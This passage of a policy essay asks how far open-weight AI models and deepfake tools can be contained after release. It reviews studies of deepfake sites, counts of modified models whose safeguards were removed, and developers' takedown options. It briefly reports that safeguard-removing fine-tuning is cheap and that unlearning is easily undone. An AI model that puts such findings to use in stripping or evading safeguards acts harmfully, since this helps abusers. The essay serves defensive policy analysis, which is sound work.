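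Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three other sites for 48 weeks from November 2024, including 23 weeks after the House vote. One site is a large message board, and they call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

To estimate the effect, the researchers needed to know how many posts there would have been without the vote and the closure. Each site also has sections for other kinds of pornography, which those events should have affected much less. The researchers used a method called synthetic control, which finds the weighted mix of those other sections that best matches the deepfake section before the vote. Suppose a mix of 60 per cent of one section and 40 per cent of another had matched the deepfake section closely for months. The researchers could then use the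 same mix to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have had afterwards, and the measured effect is the difference between that estimate and the real count.

A gap can also appear by chance. To check for this, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section, as if the events had targeted it, and ranked the results. If the deepfake section differs from its estimate more than any other section does, chance is a less likely explanation.

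| What they counted | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message board: posts in a section for adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A: deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A: newly active contributors of deepfakes | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B: posts labelled AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B: newly active contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 | 1st of 56 |
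| Website B: posts labelled as fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B: celebrity posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Five of the seven measures rose, and the other two showed no clear change. The message board result is statistically the weakest, because with only ten sections to rank, even a first-place section would have had a one-in-ten chance of ranking there by luck. But it may be the most worrying, because in a sample of 1,000 threads on the board, 86 per cent began with a request for a fake sexual image, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends.

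Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved the activity elsewhere. Their data are good evidence that activity did not decline on these three sites. The data can't show whether total activity fell, because the researchers did not count what disappeared with MrDeepfakes or track where its users went.

A rough calculation suggests that former MrDeepfakes users account for only part of Website A's growth. Earlier research found 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 posts a week if spread evenly over its seven years. Website A gained more than five times as many posts a week. It also gained about 2,500 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than MrDeepfakes was known to have had in total.

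Better tools may explain some of the rest. Kamachee and colleagues describe how open-weight video models were becoming good enough in 2025 to make convincing sexual deepfakes, much as image models had in 2022. That would increase posting only in the deepfake sections, so the synthetic control estimate would include the increase in the effect of the vote and the closure. These figures also make it less likely that the total number of posts fell. But nobody counted viewers, and MrDeepfakes was known for its videos, each of which might reach far more people than a picture on a message board.

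The timing is also hard to interpret. Posting on Website A began to diverge in mid-March, around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act and well before the House vote. The message board was offline from 14 to 25 April after an unrelated incident, and returned only three days before the vote.

The study also did not test what happens when sites take the images down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on any of the three sites. Website A appears to ignore requests, and posts on the message board disappear on their own within days, usually before anyone could process a complaint. Website B is a less clear case, because it seems to honour requests in general and lists more than 700 people and companies that have made them. The Take It Down Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, long after the study ended. A similar study of the months since then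 would give better evidence of whether the law works.

MrDeepfakes closed because a provider withdrew its service, and Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment processors. Pressure from companies that a site depends on can work within days and without a court order, but it has limits. Civitai lost the ability to take card payments that May despite its new rules, and turned to cryptocurrency.

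### Language models without their safeguards

People also publish open-weight language models that they have modified to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from the security research company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each original.

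The people who modify models are mostly not the ones who make compressed copies of them. At least 1,055 accounts published modified models, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Compression is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36 per cent. One account had published 192 modified models, from which others had made about 1,800 copies.

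If Hugging Face deletes an original model whose safeguards have been removed, the compressed copies remain, and those are the versions that most people with an ordinary laptop can use. Removing safeguards became much easier in late 2025, and the number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A host that deletes them one by one is unlikely to keep up.

But closing the three largest copying accounts would remove half of the compressed copies at once. It would not remove half of the models, since several accounts may have copied the same one. Other people could also take over the copying, which is largely automated, though they would need time to rebuild the collection, and users would need time to find it.

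One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. It had published 936 copies, 11 per cent of the total. 10a Labs says that copies of these remain elsewhere, but does not say how many, or whether fewer people used the models afterwards. Apparently nobody took this good opportunity to measure the effects of a removal.

Closing such accounts would also affect ordinary users. Another of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as copies of models without safeguards. A host could delete just those, but it would first have to identify them correctly. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not have people check the model's accuracy. That is acceptable for a rough count but not for automatic deletion.

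### Easy to install

The number of models on Hugging Face is a poor guide to how much people build with them. 10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed a quarter of them, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, as plainly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Developers were publishing about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

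The growth picked up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models. It coincided with improvements to a popular service that lets people install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that service, and 14 per cent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because the service offers it by default, according to 10a Labs.

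The timing fits the idea that convenience matters more than supply, but doesn't prove it. AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025, and they make it quicker to write any sort of application. The number of applications also doesn't show how many people use them, since some may have thousands of users and others only their author.

Users of image models showed a similar preference for the easy option. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual models built on Stable Diffusion and found 37,075 based on version 1 and 19,015 based on a later version called SDXL, but only 186 based on version 2, which was trained without sexual images. Anyone could have trained version 2 to produce such images, but hardly anybody did, probably because version 1 was still available and needed less work. Other differences between the versions may also have contributed.

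People who build applications with modified language models may be just as reluctant to do extra work. If the installation service stopped offering the most popular family, some would download the files elsewhere and set them up by hand, some would switch to a model the service still offered, and some might settle for one with its safeguards intact. The service could test this by removing the models and counting what its users installed instead.

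## How do these lessons apply to a developer of open-weight models?

A developer that discovers serious misuse of its model can make the model harder to find and run, which would probably stop many casual users. It can do much less about a few determined people capable of great harm, because each needs only one copy. The developer's most important decisions about that kind of misuse therefore come before release.

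### How weights differ from code, films and images

The most obvious difference between open-weight models and earlier software such as DeCSS is size. At 100 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to download, the full VibeVoice model takes 23 minutes, and a four-gigabyte compressed model takes about five minutes. DeCSS was only a few kilobytes and would take less than a millisecond.

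File size makes sharing difficult only for the largest models, and it matters less as internet connections improve. In 2000, an unlocked DVD film was awkward to share because it was about four gigabytes, but a model of that size is easy to share today.

A model's size is a greater burden for anyone hosting a mirror. A thousand downloads of a one-terabyte model add up to a petabyte of traffic, which would take about two and a half years over a 100-megabit connection. Torrents spread the load among users, as they did with LLaMA, but only while enough users stay online. Most people will get a very large model from one of the few companies that can afford to host it.

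The largest models also need unusual hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. They take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta suggests running the model on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, a setup few people own.

Other people soon reduce these requirements. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a compressed version on Hugging Face, with a one-line command to download and start it. At half a byte per number, the model would shrink to about 408 gigabytes, which would take nine hours to download. That is still too big for an ordinary laptop, but many models are far smaller. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026).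 The image models that people use to make sexual deepfakes also run on personal computers.

Unlike youtube-dl, weights need no maintenance. A saved model will still work in ten years if its owner keeps the software that runs it. Pressuring maintainers, as Nintendo did with Switch emulators, would therefore do little to disable a model.

A model loses its lead as rivals improve. Bengio and colleagues describe judging a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to that from the models and other tools people already have. The same test can apply to withdrawing a model, which does little to prevent fraud if a rival model is almost as good for that purpose.

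Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. The benefits of withdrawing models may also add up. Each developer can argue that removing its own model would be pointless while rival models remain available, even if removing several at once would help. In Britain, blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not lead people to paid services, but blocking 19 sites together did.

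Finally, AI is weakening one source of friction, lack of skill. Someone who can't follow installation instructions can ask an AI assistant to carry them out. The assistant may refuse to help with abuse, but it usually can't tell from a request to install a file what the file is for. Removing a model's safeguards is already cheap for people who know how. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of further training, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to train it further than that. Time, money, hardware and the risk of getting caught will probably remain obstacles for longer.

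### The responses available

| Response | What it acts on | Whom it is most likely to stop | Closest case | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the developer's own copy | A source copy and the best-known access channel | People who don't have the model yet and won't search for it | Stable Diffusion 1.5: monthly downloads from the most obvious page fell by about 60%, perhaps for other reasons | Breaks software that fetches the model |
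| Ask hosts to remove copies and derivatives | Source copies and access channels | Casual users | Civitai: about a tenth of the deleted models, or fewer, reappeared on Hugging Face within months | Staff time, and mistakes like those over Claude Code |
| Share fingerprints between hosts | New uploads | People who re-upload unchanged files | Christchurch video: Facebook blocked about 80% of the copies it found | Hosts must all take part, and mistakes spread |
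| Ask companies that run the model to stop | Access channels | People without suitable hardware | Cobalt Strike: 80% fewer cracked copies in use, by its owner's count | Lawful customers lose a service |
| Revoke the licence | The people involved | Established companies | MS-Celeb-1M: many projects disregarded its terms | Lawful users stop, while abusers ignore it |
| Release a replacement | Demand | Ordinary users | Log4j: about half of downloads switched within weeks | Development work |
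| Sue | The people involved | Businesses and prolific uploaders | Yuzu: its developers settled in about a week, but forks continued | Legal fees and publicity |
| Choose how publicly to announce the action | Demand | Ordinary users who would object to the misuse | kino.to: news stories may have sent some readers to other pirate sites | Publicity can help abusers, and silence leaves everyone else uninformed |

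The easiest response is to remove the official copy, which the developer can do without anyone else's agreement. Meta offers Muse Spark Open for download through Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft. Apple's software for running the model fetches the weights from Hugging Face, so withdrawing the files would break the simplest way to install it on a Mac. The developer should keep the download page to explain the problem and offer an alternative. Runway did not do this for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

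Copies on other accounts take more work to remove. Casper and colleagues point out that hosts already struggle to find models that break their rules, because there are so many. A developer can help by giving hosts a list of copies, starting with the most popular ones and those from the accounts that publish the most. 10a Labs counted compressed copies of models without safeguards and found that three accounts had made about half of them.

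The developer will have a stronger case against a derivative made for abuse, which hosts can ban under their own terms, than against an unchanged copy that the licence allows. It should leave harmless derivatives alone where it can tell them apart from abusive ones, since a medical note-taking tool and a fraud tool may be built from the same model.

Fingerprints would save the developer from reporting the same file repeatedly, but ordinary hashes miss modified copies. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that a developer can build into the weights, for example as a faint pattern of noise, and some of these might survive modification. It is still difficult to make a watermark both hard to remove and hard to notice, and one added after release won't appear in copies people already have.

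For a very large model, a developer's most useful request may be to the companies that run it for others. Meta named seven such companies for Muse Spark Open. If they all stopped running the model, most people without powerful hardware would have to find another provider or rent a server and set it up themselves, which would probably deter many casual users. Stopping would also cut off every lawful customer, so a developer might first ask the companies to watch for the particular abuse and close the accounts involved.

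Revoking a licence is likely to achieve less. The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, has no clause letting the developer cancel it. A developer that writes its own terms, as Meta did for Muse Spark Open, can include a right to end the licence of anyone who misuses the model. Unsloth's page lists Meta's licence for the compressed version too, so honest users can still find the terms. Someone who makes sexual images of a colleague is unlikely to care about the terms. It is also unclear whether a developer has a copyright in its weights to enforce.

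Lawsuits are useful against a few visible targets, such as a company selling a "nudify" service based on the model. The film studios stopped 321 Studios and RealNetworks this way, but DeCSS remained available. Suing hobbyists who host mirrors could provoke others to spread more copies in protest, as happened with DeCSS.

A replacement model mostly helps indirectly. If ordinary users move to it, hosts will face less resistance when they remove mirrors of the old model. The best place for the replacement is the old model's address, which is another reason to keep that page.

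The developer also has to decide when to speak publicly. It could first privately contact hosts and the companies running the model, so that they can act before people rush to save copies. Hundreds of Civitai users rushed to save copies during the grace period before the site deleted models of real people. A later public notice could explain the abuse without naming the tools or sites involved. If the developer never spoke publicly, harmless users would have no reason to stop using the model.

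### Two kinds of misuse

These responses help most when many people each do a limited amount of harm. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. One image can devastate the person in it, but no single user makes most of the images, and many of the users are teenagers with little skill. If a takedown deters a third of users, it may spare many victims, even though the rest continue.

That third is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. The evidence on displacement is also discouraging, because posting rose on other sites around the time MrDeepfakes closed. Still, a developer's effort can be worthwhile without stopping everyone, and the developer can repeat measures that take little effort, such as removing popular copies.

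The calculation changes if a few people could each do enormous harm, for example by using a model to help make a biological weapon. In the most extreme case of the earlier worked example, use fell by 59 per cent but harm fell by only 10 per cent. If a weapon could kill thousands, one remaining user might do more harm than all the people who gave up would have done.

Making a model harder to obtain won't necessarily stop someone who lacks scientific training. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes people of low or moderate skill acquiring known chemical or biological weapons. Such people may be very determined. A missing download page might delay them by an afternoon, when the rest of the plan would take months.

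Some delay could still be useful. If an open-weight model can find flaws in common software, a few weeks may give companies time to install patches. But the delay ends when an attacker finds a mirror, or when a rival releases an equally capable model, which may not take long.

After that, governments and companies would have to focus on what an attacker needs besides the model, as the campaign against Cobalt Strike targeted servers. Bengio and colleagues list a similar measure for biological weapons, which is for companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences before supplying them. This would work against someone who already has the weights, although there is little evidence yet on how well such measures stop attackers who use AI.

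Many crimes fall between deepfakes and biological weapons. As tools like ARTEX improve, people who put in little effort may be able to do serious damage, which would make deterring casual users more valuable.

### What Meta says it would do after release

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out how the company decides whether to release its most capable models. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Meta says it applies the same standards to open and closed models.

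Most of the commitments concern the period before release. Meta says it will test an open-weight model against attackers who can train it further. It will also try training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. If Meta rates a model as high risk, it will release the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The rule for that level in the previous version was "Do not release", but a model had to meet a stricter test to be rated high risk.

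After release, Meta promises to look for incidents, report critical ones "as appropriate" and monitor how well its safeguards work. It also promises to promptly update its published risk report if a model plays a part in a major incident. Meta's framework has no step for withdrawing the weights or asking hosts to remove copies. It requires safeguards for riskier models to stay in place throughout a model's life, but Meta can ensure this only on its own servers.

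It makes some sense to leave out a takedown plan, because the framework covers only disasters whose effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a takedown would help least in those cases. A takedown might help more with sexual deepfakes, which are outside the framework's scope, though Meta says it has other processes for other risks. Even for a catastrophic risk, agreeing in advance whom to call would take Meta very little effort and might save a few days.

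When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it said it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. Meta also said the model met the release thresholds in the company's "Superintelligence Scaling Framework". That framework has a different name from the April document and may contain different commitments. The announcement includes no plan for dealing with serious misuse.

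At least 12 companies had published frameworks like Meta's by November 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report*, an update on how developers manage risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Other developers may have made different commitments about what happens after release.

### The case for deciding before release

The history of containment gives developers a strong reason to put most of their effort into the period before release, when they can still change the model or withhold it. Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, Meta would not say whether it planned to open the weights. Opening them would not necessarily bring lighter regulation in Europe, because the AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover the most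 capable models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. In the 2025 update, they found that fewer than 100 training examples could undo some "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

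Filtering has limits too. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work better for whole areas of science than for simpler behaviour such as producing offensive text. In one experiment they describe, a model that had not learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answers, and a determined user could do the same with a textbook.

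A developer can also release the model in stages. It first runs the model on its own servers and lets people use or even fine-tune it there. It can then see what they try to do and delay the open release if it finds a serious problem. This works only if the weights stay on the developer's servers, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Most people who misuse a model are probably not determined, which is the best objection to relying on decisions made before release. If a developer assumes that takedowns are useless because experts can evade them, it may leave a harmful tool within easy reach of thousands of people who would not have looked elsewhere. Testing also can't reveal every use that people will find for a model, so some problems will appear only after release.

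Keeping a model closed also has drawbacks. With open weights, researchers can examine a model independently, and people can adapt it for languages that large companies neglect or use it without sending private data to anyone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would itself be dangerous. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but that does not make the concern wrong. For a small speech or image model, these benefits may justify release despite some risk of misuse, especially if the developer is ready to respond to misuse.

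The objection is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. Most misusers might give up, but the developer would be relying on all of them to do so. If testing suggests that an open model would add substantially to that risk, a plan to take it down later is not a good reason to release it.

With less dangerous models, a developer can prepare for a takedown before publishing. It can record hashes of the files, agree on contacts at the main hosts, and write a licence that allows it to act against abuse. It can also ask the companies that will run the model to keep a way to switch customers to a replacement. The developer must add any watermark to the weights before the first download.
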